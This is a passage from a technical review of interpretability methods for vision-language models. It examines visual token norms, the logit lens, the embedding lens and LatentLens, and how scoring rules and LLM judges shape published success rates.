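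Rescaling a vector just before decoding it therefore does not change the reading, but rescaling the projector's output can change the reading at every later layer. The first attention sublayer normalizes the rescaled token and produces the same update as before. But adding that update to a shorter vector gives a sum that points in a different direction, and the next sublayer takes this sum as its input.

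If the direction of a LLaVA visual token changes by about a degree between two layers, the lens decodes nearly the same vector at both. Finding "cat" at both layers is then only slightly stronger evidence than finding it once.

A small turn can still change the top word. The cat and car patches in the earlier example decoded to different words, although their vectors were only 0.8 degrees apart. LLaVA's visual tokens also share a large common component, so even a slow turn may change their top words.

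### Do long visual tokens harm the model?

Qi and colleagues argue that long visual tokens make it harder for the model to use each patch's position. Attention compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from another, and longer vectors give larger scores. They propose that the model compensates by giving visual tokens less attention, which also weakens information about their order. In support, they report that shuffling LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens before they entered the language model lowered accuracy on four benchmarks by only 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

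Li and colleagues object that a pre-norm model normalizes each token before computing its query and key, so the token's length does not affect the attention score. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, rely on the same property and note that it holds for every language model they use. The objection seems correct. The shuffling result still shows that these benchmarks hardly depend on token order, but this could have other causes. For example, CLIP adds position information to each patch before the shuffling.

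The alternative explanation from Li and colleagues is that a visual token turns too slowly to line up with related text, which makes it harder for attention to find. Their proof has a weakness. They assume that the turns are in random directions, in which case each layer multiplies the expected cosine similarity between a visual token and a text token by

$$\gamma = \cos\theta_{\text{vis}}\,\cos\theta_{\text{txt}}$$

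They show that $\gamma$ is largest when the two angles are equal, if the product of their tangents stays fixed. But shortening the visual tokens increases $\theta_{\text{vis}}$ without reducing $\theta_{\text{txt}}$, so the product changes. With the LLaVA angles from the illustration, shortening the visual token to the length of a text token lowers $\gamma$ from 0.73 to 0.54, and the similarity declines faster. Random turns are also a poor model of trained layers, which presumably move related tokens in related directions. The support for the claim that long tokens do harm therefore comes mainly from experiments.

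#### Retraining with shorter tokens

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-style models with an extra normalization layer after the projector. They built them on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with SigLIP as the image encoder. The extra layer first gives every visual token a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, then multiplies its entries by learned weights. The researchers started all these weights at

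$$g_{\text{init}} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $T$ is the average length of the language model's word embeddings. Visual tokens then start training at the same length as words.

This creates a problem for training. With $T$ around 1 and $d$ in the thousands, the weights start at about 0.01 to 0.02. The training signal passes back through the same weights to reach the projector and the image encoder, so it becomes 50 to 100 times weaker. To correct this, the researchers use global weight compensation, which divides the returning signal by the average size of the weights. This roughly restores its strength and leaves the visual tokens unchanged.

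The table gives the results on five benchmarks that use images. The last column is the plain average of the five.

| Language model | Version | MMBench | MM-Star | POPE | SEED-Bench-2 | OCRBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No extra layer | 71.39 | 37.72 | 88.14 | 42.86 | 40.70 | 56.16 |
| | Extra layer | 72.16 | 41.19 | 88.88 | 47.26 | 45.60 | 59.02 |
| | Extra layer with compensation | 71.82 | 41.24 | 88.26 | 45.56 | 44.10 | 58.20 |
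| Qwen2.5-7B | No extra layer | 76.80 | 50.34 | 87.51 | 56.65 | 47.00 | 63.66 |
| | Extra layer | 75.60 | 48.08 | 87.83 | 59.51 | 47.60 | 63.72 |
| | Extra layer with compensation | 77.66 | 50.58 | 87.87 | 58.27 | 49.40 | 64.76 |

With Llama, the extra layer raised scores on all five benchmarks, and compensation made the gains slightly smaller on average. With Qwen, the extra layer alone lowered two scores and barely changed the average, but the extra layer with compensation raised all five. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.24 points on MM-Star, and could be due to chance, since the researchers used a single random seed throughout. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gains of three to five points with Llama.

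Llama's largest gain was on MMLU, a general knowledge test with no images. Its score rose from 45.19 to 53.21 with the extra layer and to 51.60 with compensation. Visual tokens can't affect the answer to a question without an image, so this gain must come from a difference in how training changed the language model's weights. Training on shorter visual tokens may have disturbed the model's existing knowledge less.

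The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of average length, because the extra layer also gives all visual tokens nearly the same length, including sink tokens that would otherwise be much longer than the rest. Li and colleagues trained another version in which the layer's weights started at 1, so that the visual tokens were even in length but still long. After the first stage of training, the weights still averaged 0.96. Comparing this version with the short-token version on benchmarks would help separate the two effects.

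The experiment also doesn't imply that visual tokens should be exactly as long as words. When the weights started at the small value, they roughly doubled during the first stage, from about 0.02 to 0.04. The visual tokens also turned more slowly as training went on, until their speed levelled off. Li and colleagues conclude that some difference in speed between images and text may be appropriate.

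#### Shrinking tokens without retraining

Fan and colleagues multiplied the projector's output by 0.01 and passed it to the finished model without retraining. The early layers then changed the visual tokens about as actively as they change text, which supports the explanation that large norms make visual tokens change direction slowly. But the model's visual understanding got worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that the large norms are useful because they let visual tokens pass through the early layers almost unchanged, which suits tokens that already resemble text from the middle layers.

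This result need not contradict the gains from retraining, because the two experiments test different things. In a finished model, every layer has adapted to visual tokens of a certain length. Suppose a token of length 40 receives an update of length 1 at right angles. The sum points almost entirely in the token's original direction. If we shrink the token to length 0.4, the first update is the same, but the sum now points mostly in the direction of the update, 68 degrees from the token's original direction. The next sublayer receives a vector unlike those it was trained on, and the error carries through the rest of the model. We should expect shrinking the tokens to do damage whether or not long tokens were a good design.

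When Li and colleagues shortened the visual tokens before training, the projector and the language model could adapt to the new length. The early layers could learn useful updates for visual tokens, and the projector could learn to produce vectors that those updates improve. So a model trained with long visual tokens can depend on their length, even if it would have done as well or better had it been trained with short ones.

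The factor of 0.01 was also too small to match the length of word embeddings. It reduces the length of an average LLaVA-1.5 visual token from 39.96 to 0.40, well below the 1.08 of a word embedding. Testing several factors, including one that matches the two lengths, would show how much of the damage comes from shrinking the tokens too much.

Gröger and colleagues provide more evidence that models can start from short visual tokens. They set the projector's weights by a formula instead of training them on captions, then trained the whole model in the usual way. The formula gives the projector's output approximately the same mean and spread as the word embeddings, and therefore a similar typical length. This method beat the standard procedure in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of the standard score in the other four. They also tried matching the vectors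 that text has after deeper layers, but the word embeddings were the best target. These results count against the idea that visual tokens have to start out at the length of middle-layer text, though the later training could have lengthened them.

#### Vectors that a model feeds back to itself

The problem of mismatched lengths also arises in models that generate their own visual vectors. Monet-7B, built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can produce a vector in place of a word and use it as its next input, to represent an intermediate image. In *Fill the GAP*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that these vectors were about 4.7 times as long as the visual tokens from the input image, even after the final normalization.

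A normalized vector can be this long because of the learned weights. Normalization first scales the vector to a length of about 60, the square root of its number of entries, 3,584. The weights, which have a norm of 240.7, then make it about four times longer. That length is harmless when the model's next step is to score words, but it is far too long when the model uses the vector as an input.

Miao and colleagues rescaled each of these vectors to the average length of the input image's visual tokens, without further training. Monet's score rose from 70.75 to 71.63 on HRBench4K, a test of detail in high-resolution images, and from 61.30 to 63.30 on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images. The rescaling brought the vectors closer to a length the model already handled, whereas shrinking LLaVA's tokens took them away from one. Length was only part of Monet's problem, since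 its rescaled MathVista score was still below the 68.50 of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

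## Reading visual tokens with the unembedding matrix

The logit lens needs no training, so it is often the first method researchers try on visual tokens. Published success rates run from 2% to almost 90%. Part of this range comes from differences between models and layers, but much of it comes from how researchers score the words the lens returns.

### The procedure

A typical experiment has five steps:

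1. Choose images in which people have labelled the objects. Many studies use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with an outline and a class name for each object from 80 classes. The outline determines which visual tokens lie on the object. In LLaVA-1.5 each token corresponds to a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Models that merge neighbouring patches have larger cells, such as the 28-by-28-pixel cells in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026).
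2. Run the model once on each image and record the vector at every visual position, at the input and after each layer. A language model with 32 layers gives 33 vectors per token.
3. Apply the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to each vector, which gives a score for every vocabulary item.
4. Sort the scores and keep the top $k$ items, usually one or five.
5. Compare these items with the label or with the picture itself.

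Researchers usually display the readings as a heat map of layers against token positions. Each cell holds the top word and one number, such as the word's probability or rank, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes. For images, laying one layer's readings over the picture often helps. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) gives each object a set of keywords and colours a grid cell when its decoded word belongs to that object's set. These maps help researchers spot patterns, but calculating a success rate also requires a rule for what counts as a success.

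### One set of readings, many success rates

Suppose a picture shows a dog on grass, and "dog" is its only label. The model has eight visual tokens, and at some layer the lens returns these (invented) readings:

| Patch | Top three items | Highest-ranked of "dog", "cat" and "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | "dog", "pupp", "nose" | dog |
| Dog's ear | "ear", "fur", "dog" | dog |
| Dog's back | "brown", "fur", "," | dog |
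| Dog's tail | ",", "the", "tail" | cat |
| Grass | "grass", "green", "lawn" | dog |
| Grass | ",", "a", "in" | cat |
| Grass | "the", "dog", "." | dog |
| Grass | "field", "green", "a" | car |

Seven reasonable scoring rules give seven different results:

| Rule | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top word is "dog", all tokens | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Top word is "dog", only tokens on the dog | 1 of 4 | 25% |
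| "dog" is in the top three, all tokens | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| "dog" is in the top three, only tokens on the dog | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| "dog" ranks above "cat" and "car", all tokens | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| A judge finds a word in the top three that fits the patch or the rest of the picture, all tokens | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Top word is "dog" for at least one token in the image | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The last rule tests whether the object can be detected anywhere in the image, while the second tests whether the tokens on the object name it. The rule with three candidate names succeeds on two patches of grass because "dog" outranks "cat" and "car" there. It would also succeed a third of the time if the lens ordered the names at random.

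Requiring the exact label is strict, since "fur" and "nose" count as failures on a dog. It is also hard to apply to the many names that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, keep only classes whose name is a single token, which leaves 56 of COCO's 80 for the Qwen3 models. *CircuitProbe* (2025) instead adds up the probabilities of all the pieces in a name. This keeps every class, but a piece can match something unrelated. If a tokenizer splits "microwave" into "micro" and "wave", a patch of sea that decodes to "wave" adds to the score for "microwave".

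An LLM judge can accept synonyms, parts and colours. Krojer and colleagues give GPT-5 the lens's top five words and the picture, with a red box around the token and its eight neighbours. The token counts as interpretable if at least one word names something in the box, expresses a related idea, or names something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5's verdicts matched the researchers' own annotations in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. The rule is generous, but for one model only 7.1% of tokens counted as interpretable, averaged over layers.

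One can also ignore the top of the list and ask how a particular word ranks against its competitors. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, score a visual token by

$$s = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbf{1}\{\text{rank}(u) > r\}$$

where $r$ is the best rank among four spellings of the target word (with and without a capital letter and a leading space) and $T^-$ is the set of competing items. The score is the share of competitors that rank below the target. For the colour of a car, the competitors are the other colour names. For an object, they are the whole remaining vocabulary, so a word at rank 321 out of 32,000 scores about 0.99 although it would never appear in a top five.

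Veikherman and colleagues tested whether this score could distinguish the region containing an object from the rest of the image. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen object region scores higher than a randomly chosen region without the object (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.90 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.53 and 0.58 for a method based on the word's probability. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks, because the rank method feeds one score per layer to a trained classifier, while the other method keeps only the highest probability across all tokens and layers. Still, a word can rise thousands of places while its probability stays close to zero, and only the rank would show this change.

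### Why published figures disagree

Neo and colleagues measured how often the logit lens succeeded on the visual tokens of two models. Cho and Kim (*Revisit What You See*, 2025) and Krojer and colleagues later tested other models under different rules.

| Study | Model and layer | Tokens scored | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, best layer for each image | On the object | Top word is the class name | 23.7% |
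| Neo and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, best layer | Same method | Top word is the class name | 6.5% |
| Cho and Kim | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, final layer | All | Top word names any labelled object in the image | 2.03% |
| Cho and Kim | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, final layer | All | The same, choosing from 176 object words | 40.44% |
| Krojer and colleagues | Three models built on OLMo, late layers | Random patches | Judge accepts any of the top five words | 60–80% |

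Neo and colleagues used 170 COCO images with fairly large objects, of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels. They applied a strict rule for matching words, but their choice of layer was lenient because they took the best one separately for each image. Suppose one image scores 40% at layer 24 and 10% at layer 27, and another image does the reverse. Taking the best layer for each image gives an average of 40%, but using either layer for both gives 25%. Reading LLaVA-1.5 at a single fixed layer should therefore give less than 23.7%. The best layer was on average 25.7 of 33 in LLaVA-1.5 and 25.1 of 29 in Qwen2-VL-2B.

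The lower rate for Qwen2-VL-2B, measured on 253 images, doesn't show that its tokens carry less information about objects. Matching readings against English class names misses the same words in Chinese, and Feucht and colleagues found that readings from the later Qwen3-VL models are often in Chinese. Scoring the readings again with translated class names would show how much of the difference this explains.

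#### The full vocabulary and a list of object names

Cho and Kim give the cleanest evidence on scoring because they changed only the list of candidate words. They decoded all 173,173 visual tokens from 500 COCO images, first with Qwen2.5-VL's full vocabulary of 151,665 items and then with 176 single-token object words, which cover 62 COCO classes. In both cases, they counted a token as a success if any of its top $k$ words named a labelled object from those classes anywhere in the image.

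| Words kept per token | Full vocabulary | 176 object words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03% | 40.44% |
| 5 | 7.87% | 69.56% |
| 10 | 12.38% | 79.78% |
| 30 | 21.72% | 89.24% |

Restricting the list raised the top-word rate twentyfold, and keeping five words instead of one raised the full-vocabulary rate about fourfold. Neither change altered the vectors or the word scores. In the full vocabulary, a correct object name often ranks below punctuation, function words and word fragments, and the shorter list removes them.

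Cho and Kim conclude that visual tokens encode rich object-level meaning that the full vocabulary hides. The table alone doesn't establish this, because a correct word is much more likely to rank high by chance in a short list. If eight of the 176 words are correct for an image, a random ordering puts a correct word first 4.5% of the time and at least one in the top 30 about 78% of the time. The 89.24% in the last row is therefore not far above chance.

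Random ordering may also be too weak a baseline for the top word. People appear in roughly half of COCO's images, and the list presumably includes "person", so a lens that put "person" first for every patch would succeed about 50% of the time without using the image. One could check for this by scoring the same readings against the labels of a different image and seeing how far the success rate falls.

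The qualitative examples support the conclusion better. When Cho and Kim restricted the list to words for surroundings, such as "river", "mountain" and "tree", the readings matched the visible regions. Because these readings followed the layout of the scene, they can't come from one word that the lens favours everywhere.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* uses the shortest possible list, two words, to map an image of a dog on grass. It checks whether "dog" or "grass" scores higher at each patch, so guessing would be right half the time. Success could mean only that the tokens separate an animal from its background, so a control compares "dog" with "cat" on six images of each animal.

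A restricted list is useful for identifying which of several known objects a patch shows. If the right word isn't on the list, the lens can only return a wrong one, so it can't reveal what the patch encodes.

### How the readings change with depth

Krojer and colleagues tested the logit lens in nine models, which paired each of three frozen language models (OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, which was trained without text). For each model, they judged 100 randomly chosen patches at each of nine layers.

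In the early layers, the judge accepted fewer than 25% of visual tokens in every model. The rate then rose sharply in most models, reaching 60% to 80% at layers 24 and 30 of the three built on OLMo. It rose little in Llama 3 with SigLIP, Llama 3 with DINOv2, and Qwen2 with SigLIP, which averaged 7.1%, 7.2% and 10.8% across layers, respectively. The best of the nine models, OLMo with CLIP, averaged 34.3%.

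Such averages depend on which layers the researchers sample. Five of the nine sampled layers were in roughly the first quarter of the model, where the lens works worst, so the average for OLMo with CLIP is far below its rate in the late layers. A layer-by-layer curve, or at least separate figures for early and late layers, is more informative.

A language model can evidently get information from visual tokens that its unembedding matrix does not turn into fitting words. Llama 3 with SigLIP had the lowest average success rate under the logit lens, but its captions scored 6.95 out of 10, the second-best result of the nine models. OLMo with CLIP scored 6.60. Other lenses find fitting words for many of the tokens that the logit lens does not.

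Feucht and colleagues found a similar improvement in late layers with a different rule. For each COCO class, they took the highest probability of the class name at any visual token in an image, then compared images that contain the object with images that don't. In Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 models, the logit lens clearly separated the two groups only in late layers.

The plain lens was much worse at showing where the object was. Feucht and colleagues took each token's highest probability for the class name across layers, marked the tokens above a threshold, and compared them with the object's outline. They divided the area shared by the two regions by the total area the regions cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.161 and Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 0.223. As a control, they first passed the vectors through the weights of randomly chosen attention heads, which gave 0.167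 and 0.157. On the larger model, the plain lens therefore did no better than the control by this measure, though it did do better on a second measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold, with 0.374 against 0.302. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may store general information about the image at arbitrary positions, which would blur any map of this kind.

Words drawn in an image also become readable late. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, applied the lens to rendered text in Qwen3-VL-8B and found that the words became decodable only from layer 24 of 36. Their decodability reached half its peak at layer 30.

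Some visual tokens become readable before the late layers. Veikherman and colleagues show readings from inside three labelled objects in LLaVA-1.6. The tokens on a plate are uninformative until the middle layers, where they start to decode to "plate", "white" and "round". But "hat" and "bowl" are already the top words for their objects in the earliest layers. These are only a few examples, but they are a reason to inspect every layer before choosing which one to read.

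### Characteristic errors

Many readings are fragments of words. Neo and colleagues found "swe" on a sweater and "diam" on its diamond pattern, and made educated guesses at the full words. These readings are more specific than the class label, so an exact-match rule undercounts them. But someone who can see the image may complete a meaningless fragment into a word that fits it. It is safer to have the fragments completed by someone who hasn't seen the image.

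Other fragments have no apparent connection to the picture. Krojer and colleagues published randomly sampled readings, which show typical output better than selected examples do. At layer 16 of Qwen2 with DINOv2, one patch yielded "CascadeType", "=nil" and "oppon". At layer 24 of Llama 3 with DINOv2, the top item for another patch was "classpath". Several of these strings come from computer code and are in the vocabulary because language models also train on code.

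Punctuation and function words are common even in late layers. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that patches decode to items such as ",", "a" and "in" at layers 26 to 28. After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". An offset shared by all visual tokens would produce this pattern. Cho and Kim also found mostly generic function words on background patches, which may contain no labelled object.

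Words in other languages need checking before they are counted as errors. Krojer and colleagues often saw Chinese words unrelated to the picture, but for a picture of a switch, Neo and colleagues found Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" that matched its content. A rule that accepts only English words rejects both kinds, but a judge can tell them apart if the words are translated first.

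A word that fits the image can also appear at the wrong position. In a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers at background patches, possibly a count of the apples. When they replaced the visual tokens at those positions with an average vector, the numbers still appeared there and the model's description of the picture did not change. So the numbers can't have depended on what those patches originally contained. Neo and colleagues suggest that they may be artifacts of the language model's processing.

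The lens also sometimes returns a prediction of the next word instead of a description. In OLMo with CLIP, a patch showing the written word "couch" yielded "so potato". "Couch potato" is a common phrase, so the token probably encodes "couch", even though the output is wrong as a description. The language model seems to treat the drawn word somewhat like a typed one and predict the word after it. In another case the lens returned "Tomato", which Krojer and colleagues describe as a correct prediction of the next word in the rendered text.

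These guesses can make a success rate too low or too high. "Potato" counts as a failure although the token carries the right information, while a correct guess at the next word may count as a success if that word is also in the picture. Images of words with a predictable continuation are useful for checking whether this is happening. If a patch showing "Eiffel" decodes to "Tower", the lens is returning the continuation, and its readings of other patches in the same layer may be continuations too.

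## Comparing visual tokens with word embeddings and with words in context

For the patch where the logit lens returned "so potato", LatentLens returned "couch", the word written in the image. LatentLens compares a visual token with the internal vectors the language model produces for words in phrases, so a match points to the word itself. Averaged over 15 models, LatentLens finds fitting words for about two-thirds of visual tokens, compared with about a quarter for the logit lens. Part of this difference probably comes from which words each lens can return and how the researchers judged them.

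### One operation with different reference vectors

All three lenses score a visual token against a collection of labelled reference vectors and return the labels with the highest scores. In the common form that Krojer and colleagues give, they differ in the reference vectors, the similarity score and the labels:

| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One per vocabulary item, from the unembedding matrix | Inner product, after the final normalization | Vocabulary item |
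| Embedding lens | One per vocabulary item, from the embedding matrix | Cosine similarity | Vocabulary item |
| LatentLens | Many per vocabulary item, from words in context at several layers | Cosine similarity | A word and the phrase around it |

The choice of similarity score can change which word ranks first, because an inner product also depends on the length of the reference vector. Suppose the vector for "cat" has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to a visual token, while the vector for "the" has length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.2. If the visual token has length 1, the inner products are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.4 for "the". The logit lens uses inner products, so it ranks "the" first, while a lens that uses cosine similarity ranks "cat" first.

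Unlike these lenses, a linear probe learns its reference vectors from labelled examples. The probe is a simple classifier trained on internal vectors. It can find information that no existing word vector matches, but only for the labels in its training data.

### The embedding lens

The simplest way to test a visual token at the input is to find the rows of the embedding matrix nearest to it. Fan and colleagues prefer this to the logit lens because they want to know what the image encoder and projector have already put into the token. A word found with the logit lens in a later layer might come from the language model's own processing.

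One comparison of the two lenses took the top five words for each visual token in COCO photographs and checked them for the labels of the objects in the picture. The embedding lens found more labels in the shallow and middle layers of all four models tested, which came from the LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families. The absolute accuracies are harder to interpret because the paper gives two scoring rules that can produce very different rates. In the text, a label counts as found if it appears at any visual token in the image, but the formula scores each token against its own label.

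A second measurement avoids the ambiguity. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the visual tokens inside each object's bounding box returned the object's label. At the input, only about 2% did. The share rose quickly over the next layers and levelled off at about 10% after layer 7. Among all visual tokens, the share stayed below 7%. The boxes also contain some background, which probably lowers the rate for objects a little.

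Krojer and colleagues report much higher rates for the same lens. Using GPT-5 as a judge, they found that 34% to 62% of visual tokens were interpretable, starting from the input layer, in the three models built on OLMo. The figure was 20% to 50% for models built on Llama 3 and below 20% for those built on Qwen2.

#### How much of the difference comes from scoring

Fan and colleagues count only the object's label, while GPT-5 follows the much looser rule described earlier and can accept "grass" for a background patch that has no label in COCO.

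Both groups studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. Krojer and colleagues tested it and five other released models, and report that the embedding lens and the logit lens typically averaged 11% to 35% on these models. For a model like LLaVA-1.5, the looser rule therefore seems to raise the rate from under 7% to between 11% and 35%. The rest of the gap to 62% must come from the choice of model.

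The choice of language model clearly matters, since the OLMo and Qwen2 versions had the same image encoders, training captions and judge. Vocabulary size may be one reason. OLMo has about 50,000 items, Llama 3 about 128,000 and Qwen2 about 152,000, and their success rates fall in that order. A larger vocabulary contains more code strings and word pieces that can outrank a fitting word.

Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, though. The embedding lens reached 70% on the released Molmo-72B model. Krojer and colleagues suggest that this model did well because its language model is OLMo, but it uses Qwen2-72B. Something in Molmo's training may have moved its visual tokens closer to word embeddings.

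A model may also answer questions about an image correctly when one of the image's tokens has no fitting neighbour. Fan and colleagues traced a patch containing a green digit 9 through every layer, and the embedding lens never returned a word related to green, yet the model correctly answered that the digit was green. When the researchers recoloured the digit blue, the model still answered "green", but its answer changed when they changed the colour around the digit. The model was apparently taking the colour from the surroundings, so no one could have predicted its answer by reading the digit's own token.

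### How LatentLens works

Krojer and colleagues argue that the natural comparison for a visual token is the internal vector of a word in context, since both change from layer to layer. Their method, LatentLens, works in three stages.

The first stage is to build the collection from 2.99 million phrases, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", which people wrote to describe regions of photographs in the Visual Genome dataset. Each phrase is run through the language model, and the vectors of its tokens are saved at eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. To limit storage, the collection keeps a random sample of at most 20 vectors for each vocabulary item at each layer. The phrases contain 26,862 different vocabulary items, so the collection has at most about 537,000 vectors per layer.

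LatentLens then computes the cosine similarity between a visual token and every stored vector from all eight layers, and returns the closest ones. A match can come from a different layer than the visual token. Even at the input, visual tokens mostly match words from the middle layers, a pattern the researchers call the Mid-Layer Leap.

Finally, the lens prints the phrase that the matching vector came from. For example, a patch of a clock tower matched the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The lens can also use the phrase to complete word fragments. If the match is "elf", the middle piece of "b", "elf" and "ry", the lens can return "belfry".

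A word's vector can reflect the words before it but not those after it, so the printed phrase can suggest more than the match supports. In one published example, a visual token matched "bald" in "the blue shirt the bald man has on". The vector for "bald" could reflect "the blue shirt the", but "man has on" had no effect on it. The vector for the first word of a phrase reflects no context.

Building the collection for one language model took about 13 hours, including 2 hours of GPU time, and 26 GB of storage. Searching it takes about 29 milliseconds per image. A released model whose training changed the language model needs its own collection, because its internal vectors no longer match those of the original. For Qwen2-VL, Krojer and colleagues ran the phrases through its own language model.

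#### The judge

GPT-5 judged each of the three lenses by its top five words, without seeing the full LatentLens phrases. In the researchers' trials, full phrases led it to report connections that weren't there or to miss real ones.

GPT-5's agreement with the researchers' own annotations had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

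Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which was 84.4%, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which works out to about 51%. A kappa of 0.68 is usually considered substantial, but the annotators were the authors, who followed the same generous definition as GPT-5. They also pooled the cases from all three lenses, so the figure can't be used to tell whether GPT-5 was more lenient with one lens than with another.

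### Results on 15 models

Averaged over all models and layers, GPT-5 accepted 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. LatentLens's advantage was largest where the logit lens did worst. For Llama 3 with the SigLIP encoder, LatentLens averaged 62.3% and the logit lens 7.1%.

The LatentLens average combines two rather different sets of models:

| Models | Visual tokens that LatentLens makes interpretable |
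|---|---|
| Nine combinations with a frozen language model | Mostly 60–85% at every layer |
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% on average |
| Molmo-72B | 78% on average |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 55–62% on average |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% on average |

The six released models average about 58%, well below the nine models the researchers trained. LLaVA-1.5's figure is close to the 60% of its tokens that Fan and colleagues classify as alive. This may be a coincidence. Scoring alive, dead and sink tokens separately would show whether LatentLens succeeds mainly on the alive ones.

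Size alone doesn't explain the low scores of the two models with 32 and 34 billion parameters, because Molmo-72B is larger and scored 78%. The low scores also don't show that these models' tokens are unreadable. Feucht and colleagues built their own LatentLens collections for four models, including LLaVA-NeXT-34B, and compared LatentLens with their verbalization lens, which multiplies a visual token by a matrix before applying the logit lens. The matrix combines the weights of attention heads that the model uses to read written words in images.

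With the same GPT-5 judge, the verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged over six layers. The two lenses performed about equally well on the other three models. Many of LLaVA-NeXT-34B's visual tokens therefore carry information that can be read as words, even though the nearest stored vectors often don't show it.

Feucht and colleagues also found that some visual tokens in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B were closest to blank tokens, such as spaces. These matches had high cosine similarity but no meaning. To avoid penalizing LatentLens for them, Feucht and colleagues retrieved 32 neighbours per visual token and kept the first five that weren't blank.

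### What changes the readings

Krojer and colleagues retrained one model, OLMo with CLIP, under different conditions. Their original version averaged 72.3% with LatentLens. The last column of the table shows how many of a token's top five words stayed the same.

| Change | Change in interpretable tokens (points) | Words shared with the original, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
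| Linear projector instead of a three-layer network | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Only the first sentence of each caption | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Spatial task instead of captioning | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Spatial task, language model also trained | −30.2 | 0.0 |

A linear projector works about as well as the larger network, so bringing visual tokens close to words in context doesn't require a complicated transformation. With the linear projector, 2.1 of the top five words on average match the original's, nearly as many as in a run that differs from the original only in its random seed.

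Even that second run shares only half of its words with the original, though Krojer and colleagues say the new words are still highly similar in meaning. The exact word therefore depends partly on chance in training, and saying that a patch "means" one particular word is more precise than the evidence supports.

In the spatial task, the model had to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. After training on this task, none of the original words remained in the top five, which is good evidence that the readings depend on training the model to produce descriptions. The image encoder doesn't have to be trained on text, since the models with DINOv2 were about as interpretable as the others.

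However, the DINOv2 models wrote worse captions, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, while the other models scored 6.6 to 7.1. A model can therefore have a high share of interpretable tokens and still describe images poorly.

The size of the collection had surprisingly little effect. The researchers drew random samples from the stored vectors and tested three models at four layers:

| Share of the collection | Interpretable tokens |
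|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

A sample of 1% of the collection may be enough in practice, and it takes up only about 250 MB. But the first row also shows that the measure is coarse, since GPT-5 still accepted most of the tokens when the sample was 0.1%, or only a few thousand vectors. Krojer and colleagues explain that a smaller collection makes the descriptions less precise but doesn't make the token uninterpretable. A token still counts as a success if its description changes from "belfry" to "building".

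### How much the 68% average shows

The same lenient judging also raises the acceptance rates for barely trained or differently trained models, so the 68% is better compared with those rates than with zero. After the switch to the spatial task, GPT-5 still accepted 38.1% of the visual tokens, on the basis of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". "Upper" may even be a correct reading, since the model had learned to tell top from bottom, but it doesn't describe what the patch shows. With a projector that had barely begun training, GPT-5 accepted about 12%.

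The instructions to GPT-5 help explain why generic words pass. A word counts as abstractly related if it is "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". The words "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which fit almost any photograph, were among the most frequent matches in this category.

Roughly 65% to 75% of the accepted words named something visible in the region itself. This is a share of words, so it doesn't directly give the success rate for tokens under a stricter rule that requires at least one such concrete word. Krojer and colleagues could calculate that rate from the judgements they already have.

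#### The corpus gives LatentLens an advantage

Every LatentLens label comes from a description of a photograph, so the collection contains "clocks" and "cows" but presumably not "CascadeType" or "classpath", which the logit lens returned for some patches. Cho and Kim greatly raised the logit lens's success rate by restricting its candidates to 176 object words. Restricting the candidates to 26,862 vocabulary items is a milder version of the same change.

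LatentLens also returns complete words, while the other two lenses return whatever pieces the tokenizer produced, so GPT-5 may accept "belfry" but reject the fragment "elf". A fairer comparison would restrict all three lenses to the same vocabulary items and complete the fragments for each. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using words in context and how much from better labels.

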